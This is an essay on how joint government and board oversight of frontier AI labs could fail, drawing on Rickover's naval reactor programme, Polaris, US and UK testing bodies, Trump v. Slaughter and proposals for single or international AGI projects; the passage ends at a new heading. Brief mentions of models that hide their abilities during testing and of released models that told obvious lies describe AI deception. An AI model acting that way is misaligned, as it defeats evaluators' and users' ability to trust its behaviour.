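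Rickover put his own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. Those in the shipyards telephoned him at least twice a week and wrote to him every week, and people there called them his spies. He questioned engineers at every level, whatever their managers thought. Charles Weaver, who ran Bettis for Westinghouse, had Rickover's approval when he chose a technical director in September 1949. Staff in Rickover's office were not allowed to socialise with contractors.

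Hewlett and Duncan conclude that Bettis had much closer ties to Rickover's office than to Westinghouse's headquarters. Rickover had only limited success at Knolls because General Electric, which was used to keeping customers at a distance, resisted for years. His arrangement with Argonne ended before he and Zinn had settled who was in charge.

Weaver also had two masters, Westinghouse and Rickover, but he had less freedom than he would have had under one. In September 1949 Rickover went over his head to Latham Osborne, the company's senior operating vice-president, and complained that Weaver wanted to spend about twice as much on research as on engineering and had no real schedule. After that Weaver could hardly tell Osborne that the customer was happy, or tell Rickover that the company would never agree to a change.

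Rickover's superiors at the navy and the AEC mostly dealt with each other through him, while Weaver's superiors talked to each other directly. This difference probably mattered more than the number of superiors each man had.

### The safety record and the complaints

By the end of January 1982, according to Duncan, the programme's reactors had run for more than 2,300 reactor-years and its ships had travelled over 49 million miles, without a reactor accident or release of radioactivity that harmed public health or safety. An accident at an army reactor killed three men in 1961, and a civilian reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. After Three Mile Island, Congress and the president both asked for Rickover's views.

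The record is impressive, though it leaves out some deaths. The navy lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, with all 228 people on board. Nobody has shown that a reactor accident sank either, but the inquiry into the *Thresher* could not establish the immediate cause, and one theory is that its reactor shut down when the crew most needed power. Both official histories are by people who worked for the government and admired the programme. Rickover suggested the first, although he agreed to let the historians reach their own conclusions.

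It is also unclear how much Rickover's freedom from supervision contributed to his reactors' safety. He tested components exhaustively, trained operators on working reactors and sent teams to audit shipyards for a week at a time. A less careful man with the same freedom could have cut all of that. Rickover also had a selfish reason to be careful, since his many enemies in the navy would have used any serious accident to get rid of him. Because a reactor accident is hard to hide, he had more to fear from one than an AI lab's chief executive would from a mistake inside the company that nobody outside could see.

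Many of the complaints about Rickover concern how he treated people. In the foreword to Duncan's book, a submariner who had worked with him calls his leadership demeaning and his interviews with young officers capricious. He also says Rickover removed every potential successor as soon as one emerged. If that is right, this made Rickover harder to replace, which served his interests but was bad for the programme.

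Other critics thought Rickover had too much influence over what the navy bought, and accused him of blocking small, cheap reactors in favour of the pressurised-water type he had developed. Duncan answers that Rickover's engineers had studied the alternatives and found them worse, and that other navies and most civilian power companies chose the same type. This is a reasonable defence of the reactor, but a weaker defence of letting one man choose it. Rickover's allies also got Congress to pass a law in 1974 making nuclear power the default for large new warships, after defence secretaries had objected to the cost for years.

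In 1985 the navy reprimanded Hyman Rickover for accepting about $67,000 worth of gifts over the years from General Dynamics, which built many of his submarines. Neither of the two agencies he worked for had stopped this while he was in office.

### Turning the man into an office

President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, the day Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over the programme. The order keeps nearly everything that had made Rickover powerful (Reagan Library, 1982). One person heads both the navy's part of the programme and the Department of Energy's, has direct access to both secretaries and directly supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories. An officer who gets the job is nominated for full admiral.

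The main change is an eight-year term for the director. The two secretaries appoint the director with the president's approval, and they can shorten or extend the term only if both agree.

Under this rule, the director stays for the eight-year term unless both secretaries want him out, so he needs to keep only one of them happy. When the term ends, he stays only if both want him to, so either one can end his time in office. Rickover needed reappointment much more often, but he could rely on Congress to get it for him. Six directors served in the 42 years after he left, an average of seven years each.

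The protection is weaker than it looks, because both secretaries work for the president, who could presumably get both signatures if he cared enough. But he can't cancel the arrangement on his own, because Congress wrote Reagan's order into law in 1984. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), a section added last December, keeps the order in force until another law changes it. The director is now also a deputy administrator of the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, but the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* lets him keep the powers in the order.

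### Polaris and the charts

The navy's Special Projects Office escaped its supervisors' control in a different way. The navy created it in 1955 under Rear Admiral William Raborn to develop a ballistic missile for the fleet. The missile became Polaris, which submarines could fire from underwater. The first submarine to carry it went on patrol at the end of 1960. Rickover's programme supplied the reactors for those submarines.

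Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, had picked Raborn because he got on with people, and let him take good officers from other jobs. The missile had the highest national priority, so suppliers had to serve it before most other customers. Raborn's office also paid rival companies to develop competing designs for some parts. For instance, Sperry and North American Aviation both built navigation systems for the submarines. Having two suppliers gave the office a second opinion and a replacement if one company failed.

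The project became famous for a management technique, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). Planners draw a project as a network of tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. For each task they collect an optimistic estimate of its duration $a$, a most likely one $m$ and a pessimistic one $b$, and calculate an expected time

$$t = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

A task that might take 2, 4 or 12 weeks has an expected time of 5 weeks. A computer then finds the longest chain of tasks, which sets the finishing date, so managers can see which delays matter.

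PERT was a sensible idea, but it apparently did little for Polaris. In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky studied how the missile's supporters dealt with threats from the rest of the government. He found that PERT did not contribute directly to the missile's technical success, and that the office deliberately cultivated the myth that it had. Hewlett and Duncan, who draw on his work, add that neither the contractors nor Raborn's own staff accepted PERT as a valid way to manage, but they put up with it because it helped Raborn sell the programme.

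In a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), Sapolsky credits computers, coloured charts and fast-talking publicists with giving the Polaris office a "truly effective management system". He argues that people's belief in the system mattered, whether or not its parts worked. The office won its fights over money and priority, and the comptrollers and auditors left it alone. Forty years after Sapolsky's study, Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, still treated it as a classic.

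Raborn still had a strong technical staff in Washington managing Polaris, led by a technical director who looked after the engineering. The office used one set of controls to build the missile and another to show visitors. Its supervisors may even have done less harm by staying away, since Polaris worked and arrived quickly. But they were lucky, because they would have seen the same charts if the engineering had been bad.

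An AI lab could do something similar with evaluation scores and risk reports. After a good presentation, an official probably won't send someone to investigate a training run, as he might if he knew he didn't understand it.

### When a second supervisor frees the person in the middle

Extending the earlier examples slightly shows how two supervisors can be weaker than one. Suppose a lab's board can judge 40% of the managers' proposals for itself and overrules those it dislikes. The managers know what they want in 90% of cases, so they get their way in 54% (0.6 × 0.9). Then a government joins as a second supervisor. It can also judge 40% of proposals, but not always the same ones as the board.

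| Arrangement | How often managers get their way |
|---|---|
| Board alone, informed about 40% | 54% |
| Board and government must both consent, each informed about 40% | 32% |
| Both must consent, but each relies on the other and is informed about only 20% | 58% |
| Either can approve, and managers choose whom to ask | 76% |

If the managers need both approvals and both supervisors keep checking, adding the government cuts the managers' real authority by two-fifths. That gain in oversight disappears if each supervisor assumes the other is checking. In this example, if each supervisor's rate of checking falls below 22.5%, the managers are freer than they were under the board alone.

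Programme heads gain most in the last case, where they can take each proposal to whichever supervisor doesn't understand it, so the supervisors stop only the proposals they both understand. Rickover was never quite in that position, since he often needed signatures from both agencies, but he came close whenever he could present one agency's wish to the other as settled. Weaver was in the second case.

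The figures are invented. They assume that supervisors who understand a proposal always disagree with the managers about it, and they leave out delay. The weapons laboratories also had many overseers, but their managers complained that the oversight smothered them rather than giving them freedom. Each of those overseers could add a requirement without going through the director, whereas Rickover's two agencies dealt with each other through him.

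### A chief executive between a board and a government

A lab's chief executive could end up in a similar position, answering to both the board and government officials. This would be easiest at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the board has some independence from the chief executive. Zuckerberg and Musk can already replace their directors, so they would gain little by playing the board off against officials.

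Secrecy would help the head of a lab most. If most of his directors were shut out of classified work, only he would know what the board and the officials had each been told. He could tell the directors that the government wants a training run to go ahead, and tell the government that the board has approved the run's safety plan. Both statements might be true, but neither side would have examined the run.

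Vague rules would also help a lab's head gain power. If the White House neither approves nor disapproves a release, as with GPT-5.6, the lab's board might take that silence as evidence that the model is safe, while the government might assume that the board has checked the model's safety.

The chief executive would also need someone to protect his job. The Senate did this for Rickover, and Microsoft did it for Sam Altman in 2023. A government could do it through an ordinary contract, since many federal contracts name key people whom the contractor may not replace without the agency's consent. Such a clause wouldn't stop the directors from dismissing him, but it would put the contract at risk if they did. It also helps if he stays for many years while officials come and go, and delivers something that politicians can see working.

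Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind is a slightly different case, because his other master is a parent company. A large secret project with its own site, staff and budget might give him some of the independence that Google refused DeepMind, much as Bettis became more independent of Westinghouse. But most of the power Westinghouse lost at Bettis went to Rickover, the government's man, rather than to Weaver. Hassabis would gain more than Weaver did only if officials needed him more than they needed Google.

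The simplest way to prevent this is for directors and officials to meet without the chief executive, as Osborne and Rickover met without Weaver. Clearances for outside directors and evaluators who report to both sides at once would also help. But each side would need a few people who can judge a training run. Otherwise, they could only compare what the chief executive had told them.

The approval rules should list the decisions that need consent from both masters, and silence from either should count as a no. That would slow the lab down, so the list would have to be short. It would include starting a large training run and using a new model to build its successor, but not hiring or travel.

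Dismissal is harder to get right. If the board and the government must agree to remove a chief executive, he can survive by pleasing either one. If either can remove him alone, he has to satisfy both, but a president could then remove him for refusing an improper order. A board could keep the sole right to dismiss him and give him a fixed term, renewable only if officials also agree. He would then have less reason to fear the government early in the term than near its end, when he might start doing what it wanted in order to keep his job.

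## Whether a government partner would act as an independent check

People who expect co-running to spread power inside a lab count the government as a new, independent party. In the earlier example, a government veto lowered the sum of squared power shares from 0.33 to 0.28, but the sum rose to 0.44 if the government and the chief executive always voted together. The case for co-running as a check therefore depends on four premises:

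- Officials want different things from the lab's leaders.
- Officials can judge what the lab tells them.
- Officials can refuse in practice.
- The government is itself divided, so no single official picks up the power that the lab's leaders lose.

Government officials can act as an independent check on a decision only if they disagree with the lab, can judge the decision, and can enforce a refusal. Suppose they disagree with about half of the lab's major decisions, can judge one in five, and can enforce a refusal half the time. If these conditions are unrelated, officials would block a decision they understand and object to only 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). The numbers are invented, but they show how three moderate weaknesses can combine to leave almost no check.

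### Whether officials want something different

Government officials sometimes act independently of a lab's leaders. The Pentagon and Anthropic, for example, fell out publicly over which military uses of Claude to allow. But the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than Anthropic did, so officials can be independent without being more careful. Their independence is enough to divide power, though co-running may not make the labs safer.

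The usual objection is that officials and executives want much the same things. Both want American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and both have reasons to keep embarrassing test results quiet. The government's testing centre is supposed to promote the industry as well as examine it. In March, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, listed AI adoption across the American economy among the centre's focus areas. On its website, NIST also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments as one of the centre's tasks.

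People also move between governments and labs. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, once led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such experience is useful, because few people without it could judge a training run, and those who leave a lab are sometimes its best-informed critics. An official's next job is probably a bigger problem than the last one, because a tester who hopes to join a lab in two years has a reason not to make enemies there. Banning officials from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would also put off some good applicants.

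Governments also come to depend on the labs' products. Britain's autumn budget gave a new biosecurity initiative £165 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The two labs may therefore contribute more than the taxpayer. Ministers would find it awkward to restrict a model that their pandemic defences relied on, although having two suppliers makes it easier than having one.

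Congress dealt with a similar conflict of interest in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics thought it was too close to the industry to license them strictly. Congress gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the other work to a separate agency. An AI tester would be more independent if it had no duty to promote American AI, if the government owned no shares in the labs, and if it paid for the models it used.

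### Whether officials can judge what the lab tells them

The American testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its budget is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the budget at $10 million a year, while the Institute for Progress puts its operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Anthropic's payments under its contracts in a single year come to about 7,000 times the lower budget estimate.

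CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The government dismissed one within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has stood in since (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Britain's institute is much stronger. According to the science ministry, DSIT, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. ABC News puts its annual budget at about eight times CAISSI's, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million from the autumn budget. But the institute can't order a lab to do anything. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. If it criticised the labs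 too harshly, they could presumably stop cooperating.

| | American centre (CAISSI) | British institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10–15 million | About $80 million, before the new money |
| How it gets models | Labs volunteer them | Labs volunteer them |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Who it answers to | Commerce Department, and informally the White House | Science ministry |

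However, the government knows more about frontier models than CAISI's budget suggests, because other agencies test them too. Under the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on classified tests, which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA probably knows as much about hacking as any lab, but it has less reason to know whether a model hides its abilities during testing, or whether a lab could safely let a model write code for its successor.

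Secrecy also limits who benefits from the tests. After reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked officials to let publication continue as far as possible, in a letter published in June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first such report, so CAISI may be withholding mostly its findings on American models. Those are the findings that would help an American lab's directors question their chief executive.

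A testing body doesn't need to be as large as the lab it tests. Ten people with the skill to plan a training run, working inside the lab with access to its unreleased models, might learn more than a hundred who get a finished model for a month. The ten would need pay that competes with the labs' and funding that a minister can't cut after an unwelcome finding. Obernolte's bill might make the centre's existence more secure. The House science committee advanced it in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

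### Whether officials can refuse

No American official has general legal power to stop the release of a model. The June order explicitly creates no licence or permit requirement, though it lets officials help a lab choose which trusted partners get a model early.

The US government has still managed to stop a release, using export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI then waited for officials before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. A veto can also work without being used, because a lab that expects a refusal may fix the problem first. Refusals could therefore be rare whether the check is weak or very strong.

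Refusing will become harder for officials as models become more useful. An official who delays a release may hear that China is catching up, that the army needs the model, or that share prices will fall. Britain's defence ministry had a similar problem with the company that ran its warhead factories, because the ministry needed the work to continue.

Smaller penalties, such as limiting a model to certain customers, requiring a particular safeguard or postponing one use of it, are easier for officials to use. With an agreed scale of severity, the lab would know in advance which penalty to expect. If officials' silence counts as a refusal, they have a real veto, but they can also punish a company they dislike by never replying. The law would therefore need a deadline after which the lab could ask a court to decide.

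### One president or many agencies

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decided how far Congress can make an agency independent of the president. Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, the president could dismiss her only for a cause such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed her and the other remaining Democrat in March 2025, citing only his administration's priorities.

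On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The decision overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had protected commissioners of independent agencies from being fired without cause. The president must now be able to remove at will officials who exercise executive power, which the Court says includes making binding rules, investigating companies and suing them. Licensing the training of AI models would almost certainly count too.

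Suppose a decision at a lab needs the support of any two of the chief executive, the board and the staff, plus the consent of both the president and an independent AI commission. If the commission is in fact independent, it and the president each have a power share of 0.29, and the squares of all the shares add up to 0.22. If the president can dismiss commissioners until he gets the answer he wants, the two vetoes are in effect one. His share is then 0.40 and the sum of squares is 0.28, the same as if the commission didn't exist.

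Chief Justice John Roberts defended presidential control as a way to ensure accountability. If one person is in charge, voters know whom to blame, whereas a group of officials can blame each other for mistakes. This argument is serious, since Admiral Rickover had two supervisors and became freer than most people with one. But elections come every four years, and voters can't punish decisions they never hear about, which is a particular problem when the work is secret. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the ruling "grievously wrong" in her dissent, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

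The Court left open whether Congress may protect from dismissal officials without executive power, or members of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. The same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her job while her lawsuit continued, because the administration had not given her a chance to defend herself (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Court has linked the Federal Reserve's special position to the national banks of the country's early years. A new AI commission has no such historical precedent, so Congress would have trouble getting it the same treatment.

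Agencies still disagree with each other. Trump's plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House came partly from coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The move might bring the testers more attention and money, and Kratsios told Congress in January that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). It would also leave fewer people between a test result and a president who wants the industry to move fast. Because the president can settle disagreements inside the executive branch, they are a poor substitute for a second veto.

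Congress, the courts and the states are separate parties from the president. The president can't dismiss a senator or a judge, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who got OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt releases, answer to their own voters. All of these usually act more slowly than a lab, and Congress could override state rules. If "the government" in a co-run lab means only officials the president can replace, it is safest to count it as one party.

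### A board that has to say yes

The most detailed proposed safeguards are for the most extreme form of co-running, a single American government project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make such a project safer, without recommending one. She wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors the nuclear weapons sites. That safety board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party.

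The project's technical teams would have to convince this board, with evidence, that the next step was safe. A supermajority would have to agree at each of these points:

1. before the main training run starts
2. after it ends, before further training refines the model
3. before staff use the model inside the project
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

These checkpoints cover the stages of development that outsiders now see least. But the plan appeared nine months before *Slaughter*, and because a board that can forbid a training run exercises executive power, the president could dismiss its members. A project of this kind has no shareholders or company directors to object. The president would share power over training runs equally with an independent board, but would hold all of it if he could replace the board's members freely.

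A carefully drafted law could preserve part of the check. Suppose two members of a five-person board oppose a training run, and the law requires approval from four-fifths of the members then serving. The president could dismiss the two opponents and win 3–0. If the law instead requires four votes, however many seats are empty, dismissing them isn't enough, because the Senate would still have to confirm a new member to supply the fourth vote. Limits on how many members can belong to one party offer less protection. The FTC had such a limit, and Trump's dismissals still left it with only Republicans.

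Hastings-Woodhouse would also give junior staff a power they lack in today's labs. Anyone on a technical team who feared an imminent disaster could have a training run halted through one senior colleague on duty. They would have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. The board would make the final decision, and restarting a run over a serious objection would require its agreement.

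For slower-moving concerns, staff could submit a formal dissent to a panel outside their chain of command. A representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous, though colleagues in a team of twenty might guess who had complained. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that people have suffered retaliation for using such channels elsewhere in government. She wants Congress to extend whistleblower protections to contractors who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

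Her plan has a larger gap, which she acknowledges, in that it does not address concentration of power. The board would judge only whether training or using a model was technically safe. Other parts of the government would decide what the country did with an approved model. An honest board could therefore approve a reliable, obedient system that a president wanted for improper purposes. To check such use, someone outside the president's control would have to see the instructions people gave the model and be able to object to them.

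### Inspectors, auditors and reports

Each large federal agency has an inspector general, who can demand documents and investigate waste or danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one who examined spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors can't stop a project, but they can tell Congress what is going wrong.

The independence of inspectors general turned out to be fragile. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. The defence secretary can also stop a Pentagon inspector general's investigation to protect national security, as long as Congress learns of it, and an AI project would give him many occasions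 to do so.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has better protection. The president appoints its head to a single 15-year term, but only Congress can remove that person. Because Congress holds the removal power, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the head may not carry out the laws. Congress could set up a similar auditor for AI, with the right to enter labs and report what it found but not to block anything.

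The same rule limits split appointments. Congress might let its own leaders choose some members of an AI commission and the president choose the rest, but the Court held in 1976 that Congress may not appoint people who enforce the law. Fixed terms give little protection if the president can end them early, though he would still have to dismiss someone openly instead of waiting for a contract to lapse.

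So Congress can make an official independent or give that official a veto, but probably can't do both. An independent auditor would have to pass its findings to someone who can act on them, such as a judge, a state official or the lab's own directors. The directors have an advantage because a president can't dismiss them unless the government has acquired that right.

Reports to Congress work best when officials can't edit or withhold them, as with the weapons laboratories' yearly assessments. They also need readers who understand them. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment with its own scientists but stopped funding it in 1995. A senator who gets a secret report on a training run may have nobody with a clearance who can explain it. During the Manhattan Project, a handful of legislators heard about the bomb and approved the money. Briefing a few legislators is a weak check if they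 can neither test what they are told nor discuss it with anyone.

### Whether several governments would check one another

One obvious advantage of foreign governments as a check is that the president can't dismiss their officials. The United States accepted such a check on the atomic bomb in August 1943, when Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec that neither of their countries would use it against a third party without the other's consent. They also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian.

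The Quebec agreement, made in secret by the American and British leaders, gave Britain as much formal power over the use of the bomb as the United States had. British representatives consented to its use at a committee meeting on 4 July 1945, and there is little sign that their government considered refusing. Britain was fighting the same war, depended on American money and hoped to share the technology afterwards. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, cut off the exchange of nuclear secrets with every country, including Britain. Leading senators were furious when they learned of the British veto in 1947, and Britain gave it up in January 1948, less than five years after the agreement was made.

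Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, had more durable rules. When Intelsat began in 1964, 61% of the votes belonged to Comsat, a private company that represented the United States. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so Comsat normally needed some European support. But Comsat also managed the satellites, so it knew more than the members who voted on its proposals. A permanent agreement in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

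The research group Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, modeled its tentative plan *An international project to develop AGI* on Intelsat. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would finance one project and ban other frontier training runs. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and further members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

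Under the plan's voting rules, the United States could make all ordinary decisions alone with its 52% share. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which lab gets the contract, need two-thirds of the votes. But while the last 23% is unsold, or if only companies buy it, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 percentage points that carry votes. That is at least 67.5%, just enough to make major decisions alone too. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

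| Decision | Who must agree at the start | American power share | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States | 1 | 1 |
| Major, by the draft treaty | The United States | 1 | 1 |
| Major, by the summary | The United States and any five other founders | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With the second condition, each of the other eight founders has a share of 0.09, and power is about as dispersed as in any example so far. Without it, the project is initially an American one with foreign investors. The list of major decisions also omits starting a training run. The members would have to agree by two-thirds of the votes on a safety policy, which might cover training, but the same 67.5% of the votes would be enough to set its terms.

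Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one country. Each member would fear losing power to the others, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median member is very unlikely to want this. The argument about the median member works if countries have equal votes. But if one country has more than half the votes, the median vote is always its own, however democratic the other members are.

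The physical safeguards might matter more than the votes. The plan would divide the encrypted model weights among the founding countries so that none had a complete copy. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of any founding country could shut them all down. A small country might then be able to stop the project even without the votes to do so. It might also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, which is one reason Washington might refuse the arrangement. The plan's author suggests a milder version in which each founder can destroy only its own chips. The author also hesitates to prefer an international project to well-regulated private companies, partly because of the risk of concentrated power. The author has grown more hesitant since the first draft for other reasons, and now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own improvement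 only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

Governments can check one another without sharing a project. American regulators had certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. When a second one crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft one day later, the European Union two days later and the United States three days later. The foreign regulators could act without a role in the American decision because each controlled its own airspace.

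Britain's AI Security Institute already does part of this for AI, since it tests American models and no American president can replace its staff. It can also be fairly open about its advice. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. But the institute lacks the equivalent of airspace. If access to the British or European market depended on its approval, a lab's leaders would have to satisfy someone outside Washington before releasing a model there. That would not affect a model that a lab and its own government kept for themselves.

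## Whether the other limits on a lab's leaders would survive

A foreign regulator can keep an American model out of its own market, but it can't stop a lab from using that model internally. Inside the lab, the people leaders already have to satisfy, mainly directors, researchers and investors, limit what they can do. Competitors and courts also limit them, but less directly. Many people who fear co-running think that it would remove these limits and that a government's consent would be a poor replacement for the consent of these groups.

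Sharing decisions with officials wouldn't by itself weaken the other limits on a lab's leaders. Officials could hold a public veto over releases while the lab kept its shareholders, its rivals and its outspoken staff. Those groups would lose influence only if the work also became secret, the labs merged, AI models replaced the researchers, or the state took over the investors' role. Some of these changes would probably accompany co-running, and others could happen without it.

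### Fewer people who know

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In an April 2025 essay, he predicted that the first lab to automate its own research would keep the automation secret for months. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the new systems were trustworthy. Only the company's leaders and some people in the executive branch would read those people's reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

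Kokotajlo thinks such a small group would probably miss serious problems, and would have far too much power if the AI systems did what the group wanted. He used to think openness was the greater danger because it helps competitors catch up.

Suppose each person who knows about a reckless plan has a 1% chance of raising the alarm. If 1,000 people know, somebody almost certainly will. If 100 know, the chance that somebody does is 63%, and if 30 know, it is 26%. The chance might be lower in practice, because leaders choose the people they trust most for a secret project.

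One reply is that officials can give clearances to people outside the project. If 20 inspectors and legislators, each with a 5% chance of objecting, join the 30 insiders, the chance that at least one person objects rises from 26% to 73%. A few independent people can therefore make up for the loss of many employees, but only if they understand the work and can act on their objections.

Legislators cleared to know about a secret programme have often been unable to evaluate it or tell the public about it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of a few members of Congress whom the White House had briefed on a secret surveillance programme, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which secrecy prevented. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public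 learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later.

A lab engineer who revealed secret information could go to prison, but legislators are protected from prosecution for revealing it in a legislative proceeding. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court confirmed the next year that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it.

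Labs also keep secrets without government involvement, and Kokotajlo expects them to. Officials would mainly raise the penalty for revealing those secrets and make it easier to exclude directors who lack clearances. A government could limit the damage from secrecy by classifying how a lab builds a model while letting the lab publish the model's abilities and safety test results. That wouldn't always work, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability can help someone reproduce it.

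### One project instead of several

Researchers at a rival lab can sometimes notice what insiders aren't allowed to report. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar examine how merging all Western AGI projects, or closing all but the leading one, would affect racing, the concentration of power and the theft of models.

A merger would end the race between Western labs, although teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit of ending the race might be small, because regulation could also slow the labs without a merger, and competition sometimes makes labs safer. A lab that wants to look more responsible than its rivals has a reason to examine their systems and publish its own safety research.

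The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and politicians who created it to beat China might refuse to let it pause.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and they give three reasons:

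- The project would have more resources than any single lab, and there would be fewer outside experts with a motive to expose wrongdoing.
- It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- It would be closer to the government. There is only one president, and he can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in six.

Designers could counteract some of this, for example by limiting the project to training models and testing their safety, and letting many private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. Davidson and Hadshar consider such rules less reliable than competition, because a lab with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly's overseers can change its rules.

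A single project would have fewer systems to defend against thieves and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more attractive target. The authors don't know which effect would be larger. The government could instead help several labs with their security.

They think it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only one project can be made secure enough, if regulation fails to slow the labs, if China can't keep up, or if someone designs a single project that actually restrains its leaders. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept much more concentrated power to reduce that risk slightly.

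### Objections from readers

Commenters on the LessWrong forum disputed several of these steps. In the most developed objection, one commenter compares each project to a draw from an urn of safe and dangerous AI systems. If every project has a 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, the risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. The commenter thinks attackers have the advantage over defenders, so a safe system that arrives first can't protect people from a dangerous one that arrives three months later.

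The authors reply that one good lab could also save the rest, for instance by finding and sharing a way to make AI safe, or by proving that the usual training methods are dangerous. They would also fear a misaligned system more if it had no powerful rivals. The commenter doubts that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. In a later exchange, after several companies had released models that told obvious lies, the authors' side had become more worried about racing. Two projects still seemed better to them than one, but six seemed worse than two.

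There was a similar disagreement about security. One reader imagined a thief with a 50% chance of robbing a single project but only a 33% chance of robbing each of three separate labs. The thief would then have a 70% chance of robbing at least one of the three. The authors replied that the government could probably protect between two and five projects to a high standard.

Other readers expected a merged project to be slow and badly managed, and some considered this its main advantage. One pointed out that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree. This worries people who fear concentrated power, because fewer people would also have to agree to misuse the project.

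### The same government in several labs

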